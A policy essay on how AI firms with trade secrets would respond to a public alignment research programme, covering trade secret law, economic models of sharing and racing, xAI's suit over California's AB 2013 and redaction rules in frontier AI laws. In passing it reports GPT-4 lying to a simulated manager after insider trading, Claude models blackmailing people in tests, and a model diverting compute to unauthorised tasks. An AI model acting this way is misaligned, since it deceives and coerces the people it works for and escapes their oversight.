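# How commercial AI firms with trade secrets would respond to a publicly overseen alignment research programme

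## What a public alignment programme would ask of firms, and what a trade secret is

Alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Universities, charities and government institutes do some of this work. Much of the rest happens inside frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, because they have the models, the computing power and the records of how the models behave in use. In a publicly overseen programme, a public body would set or supervise the research agenda, the rules of access or the terms of publication, which firms now mostly decide for themselves. How firms would respond depends a good deal on which of these the public body wanted to oversee, and on how much of the work the firms consider commercial property.

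The problem comes from how developers build these systems. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Nobody programs its behaviour line by line, and learning to predict text well does not by itself make a model follow instructions, let alone be honest. Developers therefore train it further to get the behaviour they want, and then have to check whether they got it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play a stock trader in a simulation, with orders to make money within the law. The model traded on an inside tip and then gave its simulated manager a made-up reason, so a developer who read only that explanation would have seen nothing wrong.

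Delaney and colleagues also sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one, the largest group, were about getting better human judgements into training. Nineteen were on interpretability, which means translating the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand. Ten were on robustness, or how well a model performs on unusual and hostile inputs, and nine were on evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or a tendency to use them. The remaining eleven covered topics such as honesty, power-seeking and the deliberate removal of dangerous knowledge. The counts are two years old, but the categories are still a fair guide to the work.

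### Four demands

Governments could ask for quite different things under the name of a research programme. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, treat public reporting by developers, evaluation by third parties and the reporting of harmful incidents as separate tools. A research programme could use all of these and ask for resources as well. That makes four demands, in rising order of what they cost a firm:

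1. Funding: the firm gives money or computing power to research that others carry out in the open.
2. Access: the firm lets outside researchers examine its models, records or staff, on agreed terms.
3. Confidential reporting: the firm tells a public body what it has found, and the public body keeps it confidential.
4. Publication: the firm publishes its methods and findings, or shares them with rivals.

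Funding the programme exposes no secrets, but it costs a firm more than it appears to when the firm contributes computing power instead of cash. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research itself. In ten transcripts, interviewees thought scarce computing power would be a reason not to release them, and one estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do the work of $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. The most common reason for keeping such models internal, given in twelve transcripts, was that release could help competitors. These are researchers' predictions, not company policy, but they suggest what a firm would consider before giving computing power away.

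Access is a bigger concession, because outsiders see inside the firm. The firm can still choose them, hold them to a contract and limit what they look at. The most demanding form of access is an embedded evaluator, who works inside the firm with access to internal models, records or staff. Under confidential reporting, the firm can no longer choose who reads its information. It has to trust that the agency will keep the information secure and that a later government will not change the rules on what the agency may release. Publication is the only one of the four that nobody can reverse.

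The order is rough. An evaluator who can run experiments on an unreleased model may learn far more than an agency that receives a ten-page summary, and a firm might well prefer to deal with the agency.

### What the law counts as a trade secret

American federal and state law define trade secrets in much the same way. The federal definition, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for its chapter on trade secrets, covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific, technical or engineering information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The present wording dates from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which also let owners sue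 in federal court. State law mostly follows the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute that 47 states and the District of Columbia have adopted, according to Case Western Reserve University's library guide *Trade Secrets*.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has much the same test. Information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. As WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out, this wording follows the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, so firms will meet similar tests well beyond Europe.

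These definitions have two features that matter for alignment work. The first is that a trade secret must be unknown to competitors, since the 2016 Act replaced the words "the public" with "another person who can obtain economic value". The drafters' comments on the Uniform Act, in the text that WIPO publishes, give the example of a metal-casting method that is unknown to the public but well known in the foundry industry, and so is not a trade secret. A safety technique that every frontier developer had worked out separately would also fail the test, although each developer might keep guarding it because it didn't know that the others had it.

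The other feature is that trade secrets can include failures. According to the same comments, the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work can qualify, because a competitor would gain by knowing them. The law therefore protects a developer's list of training methods that did not work as readily as it protects a successful method, though alignment researchers would very much like to see that list.

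According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Intellectual Property Toolkit*, a patent owner publishes the invention in enough detail for others to make and use it, and in return can stop them from doing so for up to 20 years. By contrast, the owner of a trade secret doesn't publish or register it and faces no time limit, but has no claim against a rival who discovers it independently or works it out from a lawfully obtained product.

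The owner's only protection is therefore secrecy, which open disclosure ends. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide test data, the US Supreme Court stated that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people under no duty of confidence loses the property right in it. The Court reasoned that the right's value lies in the competitive edge that comes from exclusive access, so it did not matter that Monsanto could still use its own data after disclosure. A single lapse may be enough to lose the secret, and a presentation from NIST, the US standards agency, gives a speech and a technical paper as examples. This is awkward for a research programme because researchers normally produce technical papers.

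Publication ends trade secret protection, but access and confidential reporting need not, provided the terms are right and include a duty of confidence. The comments on the Uniform Act treat controlled disclosure to employees and licensees as compatible with secrecy, and the USPTO counts confidentiality agreements with outside parties among an owner's reasonable efforts to keep a secret. Trade secret status does not by itself entitle a firm to refuse disclosure. The European Union directive expressly preserves laws that require firms to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest, and American courts have upheld some disclosure laws and struck down others.

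### Where safety work and commercial secrets overlap

An AI firm could claim many kinds of information as trade secrets. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, lists architecture, training data, computing resources, research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a firm is pursuing or has achieved some capability. Because there is no register of trade secrets, often a court decides whether something qualifies only when somebody disputes it, and until then a firm has an incentive to treat doubtful material as secret. Firms will therefore tend to claim more than a judge would allow.

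*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a more hopeful view. It notes that drug companies publish trial protocols, adverse-event data and statistical plans, but not their synthesis routes. It proposes that alignment researchers likewise publish the evidence behind a safety claim and keep the implementation private. This seems right as far as it goes, but evidence is easier to separate from implementation in some kinds of alignment work than in others.

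A firm can usually release a model's scores on test suites, the collections of tasks evaluators use to try out a model, without losing much competitive advantage, but the tests themselves can be more sensitive. To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators often train it further on the task or connect it to extra software, and Delaney and colleagues note that what they learn may help make models more capable generally. Hattingh imagines a firm with a new, highly efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone. In that case, describing the evidence reveals the implementation, so the drug analogy fails.

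The overlap is large for training data. The examples and human ratings that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests are kept alongside those that teach it to be helpful. This data is expensive to collect, and a rival could use it immediately.

To study a model's internals, outside interpretability researchers need its weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights has the product. The researchers' findings are much safer to release than the weights. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability research was relatively unproblematic to publish, although they also expected that firms that understood their models better would find it easier to design useful ones.

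Monitoring records show what a model did in use and when its safeguards were triggered. They would tell a competitor who the customers are and what they pay for, but little about how to build a model. Removing customer details from summaries of the records should therefore remove most of their value to a competitor. Some of the material must also stay confidential because it would show attackers how to get round the safeguards. Firms can cite this risk honestly or use it as a pretext for secrecy.

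Incident reports probably overlap least with trade secrets. They tend to embarrass the firm more than they help its rivals, and the American definitions of a trade secret depend on what others could gain from the information, so embarrassment alone is a weak basis for claiming one. The exception is a report on an incident involving an unreleased model, because it reveals that the model exists and what it can do.

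Training methods are the hardest case of all, and the reason is largely historical.

### How a safety method became a product advantage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare or rate the answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model's weights to make it more likely to give answers that people would rate highly. Delaney and colleagues record that researchers initially developed RLHF as a safety technique. It also made models much more helpful, because a model trained this way responds to what the user evidently wants rather than merely continuing the text.

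*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) reports that the model with RLHF did better than the base model on virtually all evaluations. Safety training might have been expected to make models worse at other things, a loss known in the field as the alignment tax. By then both OpenAI and Google were using RLHF on their own language models.

A public body could see this history as a success for openness, since rival firms built a safety method into their products within six years of its publication in 2017. A firm could instead conclude that the researchers gave away part of what made chatbots sell. It could then hold back even methods with no obvious commercial use, in case they prove valuable later.

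RLHF is one case of a general pattern that people noticed early. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that come out of safety work, and warns that making models more truthful, or better at modelling what users prefer, can produce them. It recommends that researchers report such gains next to their safety results and, to be more cautious, choose work that avoids them. A firm has a narrower worry, capability spillover, which is the help that a published safety finding gives a rival in building a more capable or more saleable model.

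A public programme could try to stay with research that has little spillover. Firms would least mind sharing this research, but they have little reason to do much of it. For example, Delaney and colleagues point out that certain ways of curbing power-seeking could limit a system's economic value. A rival would have little use for such a finding, and no firm has much commercial reason to produce it. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected several such areas, including safety in the interaction of many AI systems, to move slowly without outside money or effort. A public programme also cannot avoid commercially valuable methods such as RLHF, which was already used in commercial products by 2023. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that some of RLHF's flaws are fundamental, and for that reason urges developers to share their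 findings openly with other scientists.

### The range of possible responses

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) observes that frontier developers are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors, whatever they have said publicly about safety. A firm might still join a public programme willingly, to improve its reputation with customers and recruits or to help design the tests it will later have to pass. It might bargain, accepting outside researchers in exchange for a redaction right, meaning the right to remove confidential information from a report before publication. If the law obliges it to take part, it might hand over only what the text of the rule requires and claim secrecy for the rest. It might challenge the rule in court or lobby the legislature to weaken it. Or it might refuse, which is easy while a programme is voluntary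 but otherwise means accepting penalties or keeping a product off the market.

One firm could pay into a research fund, negotiate over access, report the minimum and sue over publication, all at the same time. Firms would probably resist more as the demands became more burdensome, though this is a guess, and a firm that is behind its rivals might welcome a duty to publish that applied to everyone.

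No public programme yet makes all four demands of frontier developers, so we can only infer how they would respond from partial cases. These include the UK's Alignment Project (which funds outside research), the disputes over evaluators inside the labs, and older industries in which firms have had to hand over data they would rather have kept.

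## What economic models predict about sharing safety research

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves as much for everybody else and its producer cannot stop anyone from using it. Published safety research fits this definition well. A hundred developers can use the same method for catching a deceptive AI model, and the firm that paid for the research cannot charge the other ninety-nine. Each firm pays the full cost of its own research but gets only part of the benefit, so the standard prediction is that firms will do too little of it.

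*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts an undersupply of exploratory AI safety research, for two reasons. Economists consistently find that knowledge spills over to other firms more often from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds, and exploratory research has to be paid for before anyone knows whether it will work. The paper doesn't predict an undersupply of all safety work, since much of it makes small improvements to established techniques that a firm can use in its next product.

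Secrecy gives a firm more reason to develop a safety method, because a method that rivals can't copy may earn back its cost. But it also leaves the rivals' models less safe than they could be. A public programme would have to deal with both the weak incentive to do safety research and the failure to share it. A rule that makes firms share their existing research can also make them less willing to produce more.

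### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer has found a method that makes serious accidents less likely. Keeping the method secret is worth 10 to the developer. An accident at its only rival would cost the developer 100, because customers would lose confidence in the whole industry and governments would impose restrictions. If the developer cares only about money, it shares the method when doing so cuts the chance of an accident at the rival by more than 10 percentage points.

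Suppose the method would also help the rival build a better product, and this capability spillover costs the firm 5. The threshold rises to 15 points. If the rival offers a method worth 8 in return, it falls to 7. In general:

required fall in accident risk = (value of secrecy + cost of spillover − value received) ÷ loss from a rival's accident

The firm's threshold is much higher than society's. Suppose the accident would cost everybody else another 900. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then save 10 in total, as much as the secret is worth to the firm. If the only drawback of sharing is losing the value of the secret, the firm would withhold any method that cut the risk by between 1 and 10 points, even though sharing it would make the world better off.

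The figure of 100 is the most doubtful. If a rival's chatbot gives someone bad legal advice, the rival's customers may switch to the firm, which then gains from the accident and has no reason to prevent it. The firm has a selfish reason to share safety research only when an accident would be bad enough to hurt the whole industry.

The fall in risk is also doubtful, because it depends on the rival using the method. The essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, where p(doom) means the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless developers to reject even convincing safety research. If a method would cut the risk by 20 points but the rival has only a 30 per cent chance of adopting it, the expected fall is 6 points, which is below even the threshold of 7.

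### Sharing with a competitor

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, worked out a similar trade-off for training data. Two firms each have a dataset of the same kind, which they use to train a machine-learning model that lowers their production costs. A firm with n data points has a unit cost of a + b/n^β, so extra data helps less and less. A low β means a harder learning task. The firms then compete by choosing how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition. They pool their data only if both expect higher profits, and for each firm that condition comes to:

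(2 − γ) × own cost saving from pooling > γ × present cost lead over the rival

γ measures how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for interchangeable ones. The firm with less data always wants to pool because it has no lead to lose. The firm with more data wants to pool only if its rival contributes enough data. With β at 1 and γ at 0.4, the rival must hold at least about 31 per cent of the combined data. This threshold rises to 39 per cent when γ is 0.8, and to 43 per cent if the firms also compete on price instead of quantity. Sharing is more likely when products differ more, competition is softer or the learning task is harder.

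Tsoy and Konstantinov also let the firms bargain over how much data to share. The smaller firm shares all its data, while a much larger one shares almost none. If the rival has a tenth as much data, with γ at 0.8 and β at 1, the larger firm shares about one data point in 750. Simulations with three and four firms followed the same pattern as those with two, and firms formed smaller sharing groups when products were more alike or tasks were easier.

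The formula is only a rough guide to safety research. Frontier developers sell similar products, which should discourage sharing, but alignment is a hard problem, which should encourage it. The formula also ignores legal obstacles such as antitrust law, and it has no equivalent of the 100 in the worked example. In the market it models, a rival's improvement can only hurt a firm. Safety research can prevent accidents that would hurt both firms, so the formula probably understates how willing they would be to share it.

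A better-designed contract might help. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) studied firms that compete on the quality of their predictions, and proved that there is always a data-sharing contract that leaves every firm better off. Under their preferred contract, a trusted central body collects the data and gives each firm enough to improve its predictions by the same proportion. If the leader's score rises from 80 to 88, a follower's rises from 60 to 66, and their relative market shares stay the same. The largest firm gets all the data and the smaller firms get less. No firm gains by understating how much data it has.

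A public body could run a pool like this, but the rule would work badly for safety. The developer with the weakest safety methods would get the least help, even though its accidents are the ones everybody most wants to prevent. Research findings are also harder to ration than data points, because a developer either knows how a method works or doesn't.

### Who pays for the work

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks how much safety profit-seeking firms would buy. Tsoy considers a developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost, not the developer.

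The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add more safety training before they compete for customers. More safety data means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns.

The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each is trying to take business from the others. The developer may spend too little, because its work makes every agency's chatbot safer but its fees recover only part of that benefit.

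In Tsoy's model, when agencies pay by subscription and still do some safety training of their own, the developer invests a fraction φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) of what would be best for the industry. Here φ is the developer's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its general safety data carries over to the agencies' own tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are one half, the developer invests a quarter of the ideal amount. If ρ rises to three quarters, it invests a sixteenth, so the shortfall is largest for the most widely useful work. The agencies would be willing to pay jointly for more, but because each negotiates separately, they don't.

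When the developer does more safety work, the agencies cut back by the same effective amount until they are doing none. Total safety rises only after that. By the same logic, free safety data from a public programme would at first save firms money without making their products any safer.

The analysis covers only the smaller errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. In it, an agency has no reason to help its competitors, because its profits rise when their costs do, including the cost of their accidents. For everyday safety, the loss from a rival's accident in the worked example would therefore be negative, meaning the agency would gain.

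### Safety in a race

An older literature on races deals with catastrophic risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

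Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(e × n), and the teams choose complete safety if this value is 1 or more.

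With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams run no risk of disaster. The chance is one in three with three teams and 60 per cent with five. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers it to 20 per cent. Information raises the risk. For five teams with enmity at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 60 per cent to 66.7 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and to 67.2 per cent if all of them learn everyone's.

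In this model, a team gains safety only by giving up speed. There is no safety method to share, so the model applies only indirectly to a public programme. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity, and a joint research programme might also reduce it. But a published report on an unreleased AI model would show rivals how far ahead its developer was, and such knowledge raises the risk in the modelled race.

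Later work does include safety methods that everyone can use. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, lets users explore the effects of a breakthrough that every relevant company knows about and that makes many AI systems safer with little loss of performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* warns that technical safety research alone may not be enough. One reason is risk compensation, in which a developer with a safer system may use the extra margin to go faster, as a driver with better brakes might. In the worked example, a method that should cut the rival's risk by 20 points might then cut it by only 5, and the firm would have less reason to share it.

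### Subsidies, penalties and a duty on everyone

Take the firm whose secret is worth 10, and which would lose 5 from spillover and get nothing in return (the figures are again illustrative). Governments could change its decision in several ways.

| Policy | Calculation | Fall in a rival's accident risk that makes sharing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + 5 | 15 points |
| Subsidy of 6 for sharing | 10 + 5 − 6 | 9 points |
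| Fine of 6 for withholding, always detected | 10 + 5 − 6 | 9 points |
| The same fine, detected one time in four | 10 + 5 − 1.5 | 13.5 points |
| Duty on two firms, each receiving a method worth 8 | 10 + 5 − 8 | 7 points |
| Duty on three firms, each receiving two such methods | 10 + 5 − 16 | None needed |

A subsidy for publishing safety research gives a firm the same incentive as an equal fine for withholding it, as long as the fine is certain. It rarely would be, because a regulator can't easily punish a firm for withholding a method the regulator has never heard of. A subsidy avoids this problem, but some of the money goes to firms that would have published anyway.

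A duty on all firms to share works differently because each firm also receives what the others know. With three firms, the typical firm gains from the exchange even if it prevents no accidents. A leading firm might still lobby against the rule. If its secret were worth 30 instead of 10, its threshold under the same duty would be 19 points.

The duty to share also weakens a firm's incentive to invent. Suppose a new method costs 12 to develop, is worth 5 to the firm in its own products and earns another 10 if it stays secret. If secrecy is allowed, the firm develops the method, because it returns 15 and costs 12. Under the duty, the firm keeps only the 5 and would receive its rivals' methods whether or not it had invented anything, so it doesn't develop the method. Unless the firm valued the fall in its rivals' accident risk, a government would have to contribute at least 7 for it to go ahead.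 A duty to share therefore probably needs public funding.

Tsoy reaches compatible results for safety spending. In that model, minimum safety standards never reduce total safety, and both standards and fines for accidents can raise it. Both also lower profits, and strict standards could drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies can raise both safety and profits, at public expense. Shifting existing liability between the developer and its clients changes only the fee, because the developer passes the cost on. These results assume perfect audits and enforcement, which a regulator could hardly achieve without the disputed access to firms.

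A common rule could also slow AI development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research. Each hopes to be first and considers only part of the danger its own speed creates. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they take 69 months. If one developer slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

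More safety research doesn't remove the pressure to race. In this scenario, making every developer devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent, while coordinating on speed lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The scenario is invented and the 75 per cent is assumed, so the comparison is more useful than the exact numbers. It suggests that a research programme with no influence over speed would leave most of the danger.

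In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. A single firm publishing alone would help its competitors, which gives it a reason to keep its findings secret. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also help foreign rivals. A programme that obtained partial disclosure from a few firms could not count on this effect.

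### Withholding safety as a selling point

A rival's accident can harm everyone else, but a firm might still want its rivals to be less safe so that its own products look better. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay that draws partly on conversations with current and former staff of AI firms, calls this "safety hoarding". Business customers value reliability, so a firm known as the only safe supplier could sell more. A method that stops models from cheating on their tasks could also make them more useful, as RLHF did. A firm might also save up methods so that it can comply before its competitors if regulation tightens.

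Some of the suggested motives are less flattering. A firm might hide a technique it considers too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the firm had not adopted it. It might also avoid publicising a safety problem it had no solution for. In both cases, secrecy benefits the firm even if no competitor would pay for the information.

The essay expresses confidence that leading developers keep some safety research internal, but much less about why. A commenter objected that customers would not pay for a lower risk of catastrophe. All of humanity shares that risk, so choosing a safer supplier does any one customer almost no good. An altruistic customer would reward a supplier for publishing its methods as much as for inventing them.

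The author replied that ordinary and catastrophic safety overlap. For example, an AI model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks is a nuisance to the business paying for it, and possibly a warning of something much worse. The commenter agreed with the example. I expect the argument that safety is a selling point to hold for safety that customers notice in daily use, but to be weak for safety that matters only in a catastrophe.

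The essay also gives more ordinary explanations, and its author thinks they probably account for most unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes time that busy teams don't have, and much useful safety engineering isn't novel enough to publish. Another concern is that published work could be misused. Developers may also want to keep some material out of training data. A model trained on a safety test may pass it without being safe, and some researchers worry that models trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI will learn to behave that way.

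### What the models leave out

None of these models accounts for security. Each extra organisation that holds a secret is another place it can be stolen from, so sharing raises the risk of theft even when the recipient is trustworthy. The models also leave out reputation, as Tsoy and Konstantinov acknowledge. If publishing won the firm goodwill worth 5, that goodwill would have the same effect as a subsidy of 5. Publishing can also damage a firm's reputation. A commenter on the closed-door essay complained that news articles had vilified Anthropic's Claude models after the company reported that the models had blackmailed people in tests.

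Researchers also affect how much a firm shares, because those who want to publish can threaten to leave, and those who do leave take their knowledge with them. A former OpenAI employee told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. If so, a secret worth 10 today may be worth much less in a year. A stock-market listing could lead a firm to share more or less. Shareholders may object to giving away anything valuable, but a listed firm also has to tell investors about serious risks it might have preferred not to disclose.

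Several of the predictions can be checked against what firms do. If the data-sharing model carries over to safety, firms that are behind should share more readily than leaders, and a firm should publish less as it pulls ahead. Firms of similar strength should exchange methods with each other before they include weaker ones. Many firms should also be willing to back a rule that requires every firm to share, even though they refuse to share alone, and the leader should support such a rule least.

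A firm's motives for secrecy are hard to tell apart, because it can have several at once and will usually mention the most respectable. Offering the firm different terms would help distinguish them. A firm that is short of time should accept an outside offer to write up the work. One that fears misuse, or wants to protect its tests, should be willing to share its work in confidence with a government institute or a careful rival. If a firm turns down all of these offers for a method that poses little security risk, commercial advantage becomes the most likely explanation.

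## What the law lets firms withhold, and what it forbids them to share

A government that can't persuade firms to share their safety research can order them to. In the United States, firms may then invoke the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. Even firms that want to exchange unreleased work with rivals may hold back for fear of prosecution or a lawsuit under competition law.

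### When forced disclosure takes property

The leading case is still *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Before selling a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which requires submitting test data. Monsanto sued to stop the EPA from publishing the company's data and from using it to consider competitors' applications.

The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property. It then considered whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning good reason to count on secrecy when it paid for the research and handed over the results. The answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

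- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law contained no promise of confidentiality. Governments had long regulated pesticides, so Monsanto should have known that the rules might change. It had no claim.
- From then until 30 September 1978, the law let firms mark data as trade secrets and prohibited the EPA from disclosing them. Monsanto had reason to rely on this, so breaking the promise could be a taking.
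- From 1 October 1978, a new law set out in advance what the EPA would publish and how it would use the rest. Monsanto knew this when it submitted data in return for permission to sell its products, so it had no claim.

The law survived, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of it. The justices lifted a lower court's order blocking the law and left Monsanto to seek compensation for data from the middle period.

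A public alignment programme should therefore settle its disclosure terms before it collects any information. If an agency gathered incident reports under a promise of confidentiality and a later government published them, the firms would be in the same position as Monsanto in the middle period. The government could publish if it paid compensation, but compensation for a secret training method might exceed the programme's budget.

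Firms have a better precedent in *Philip Morris v Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and the state could publish them if doing so might reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court ruled against the state. Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but as Hattingh explains, the court found that they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. The lead opinion also rejected the idea that the companies had agreed to a bargain like Monsanto's, because Massachusetts offered them only the chance to go on selling a lawful product.

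The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Horne v Department of Agriculture* (2015). It held that the government could not treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that farmers received in exchange for part of their crop. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticides are hazardous and the information Monsanto had to disclose concerned those hazards.

A frontier developer would argue that its models are like cigarettes in 2002, a lawful product whose makers had always kept their recipes secret. A state would compare them to pesticides. The state's argument looks stronger for information about what a dangerous model can do, and weaker for a training method that happens to make the model safer. Hattingh suggests avoiding the dispute by offering firms something in exchange for disclosure, such as protection from some lawsuits. A public programme could offer computing power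 or early access to government test results in return.

### xAI's suit over training data

The first serious test of these arguments in AI concerns a modest California law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, it has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including who owns the data, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. Developers do not have to reveal a model's weights, its architecture or the full contents of the datasets, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

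xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (which some later reports call SpaceXAI), sued to block the law. It claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them were all trade secrets. A press report reposted by SoylentNews gives its main example: if OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on generalities about the industry and had not shown that its own data differed from its competitors' in a way that deserved protection. Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty, but that may be because their data is less unusual than xAI's or their summaries are vaguer.

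xAI also argued that the law unconstitutionally forced it to speak. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show how cautious the judge was on this point. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, so California would have to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. He thought consumers could make some use of information about training data. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and decided only that it had not shown it was likely to. He was less receptive to xAI's complaint that the law was too vague, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

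xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges appeared sceptical of its case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

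One of xAI's better points is that AB 2013 also covers systems released before the legislature passed it, so developers could not have taken the duty into account when they built them. Monsanto's later data did not raise this problem. California can reply that it never promised secrecy, and the lack of such a promise was enough to defeat Monsanto's claim for data from before 1972. But Monsanto had given the government that data voluntarily, which xAI had not done with its own.

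Even a clear win for California would not settle much for alignment research, because a summary of datasets reveals far less than a description of how a firm trains its models to behave. If a programme demanded such a description, a firm could avoid the mistake that defeated xAI's first attempt by identifying a particular method and explaining to the judge, in a sealed filing, why rivals would want it.

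### Who sees the unredacted text

Newer laws on catastrophic risk mostly avoid this dispute by letting firms remove trade secrets from what they publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit the risk that their models will cause mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan had similar aims. They differ on who can check what a firm has removed.

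| Law or bill | What firms may keep out of the public version | Who may see the rest |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Nobody as a matter of course, though firms must keep the full text for five years |
| New York's RAISE bill, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Much the same | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request |
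| Illinois and Michigan bills of 2025 | Much the same | The attorney general, on request, and an auditor the firm hires |
| EU AI Act | Most technical documentation, which firms never have to publish | The European Commission's AI Office, on request and in confidence |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The right of access in the June bill is therefore a poor guide to the final law.

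SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and to send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Members of the public cannot obtain these documents through a public records request. However, the documents are separate from a firm's framework and do not show officials what the firm has blacked out of it.

The European approach relies on confidential access. The AI Office can request a general-purpose model's technical documentation and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to respect trade secrets. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need to assess the risk, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The public gets a summary of the training data and whatever firms release under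 the voluntary code of practice. A firm loses less under this system because competitors don't see what it submits, but outside researchers also learn little.

Private auditors could also read material that a firm won't publish. The 2025 versions of two California bills would have encouraged a market in such audits. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection from lawsuits for certified developers, and AB 1405 would have set up a register of AI auditors. But an auditor chosen and paid by a firm has a reason not to contest the firm's claims of secrecy. Hattingh makes a similar complaint about the Illinois and Michigan bills, and doubts that general auditors would have the interest or expertise to argue about trade secrets.

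### Could redactions empty the duty to disclose?

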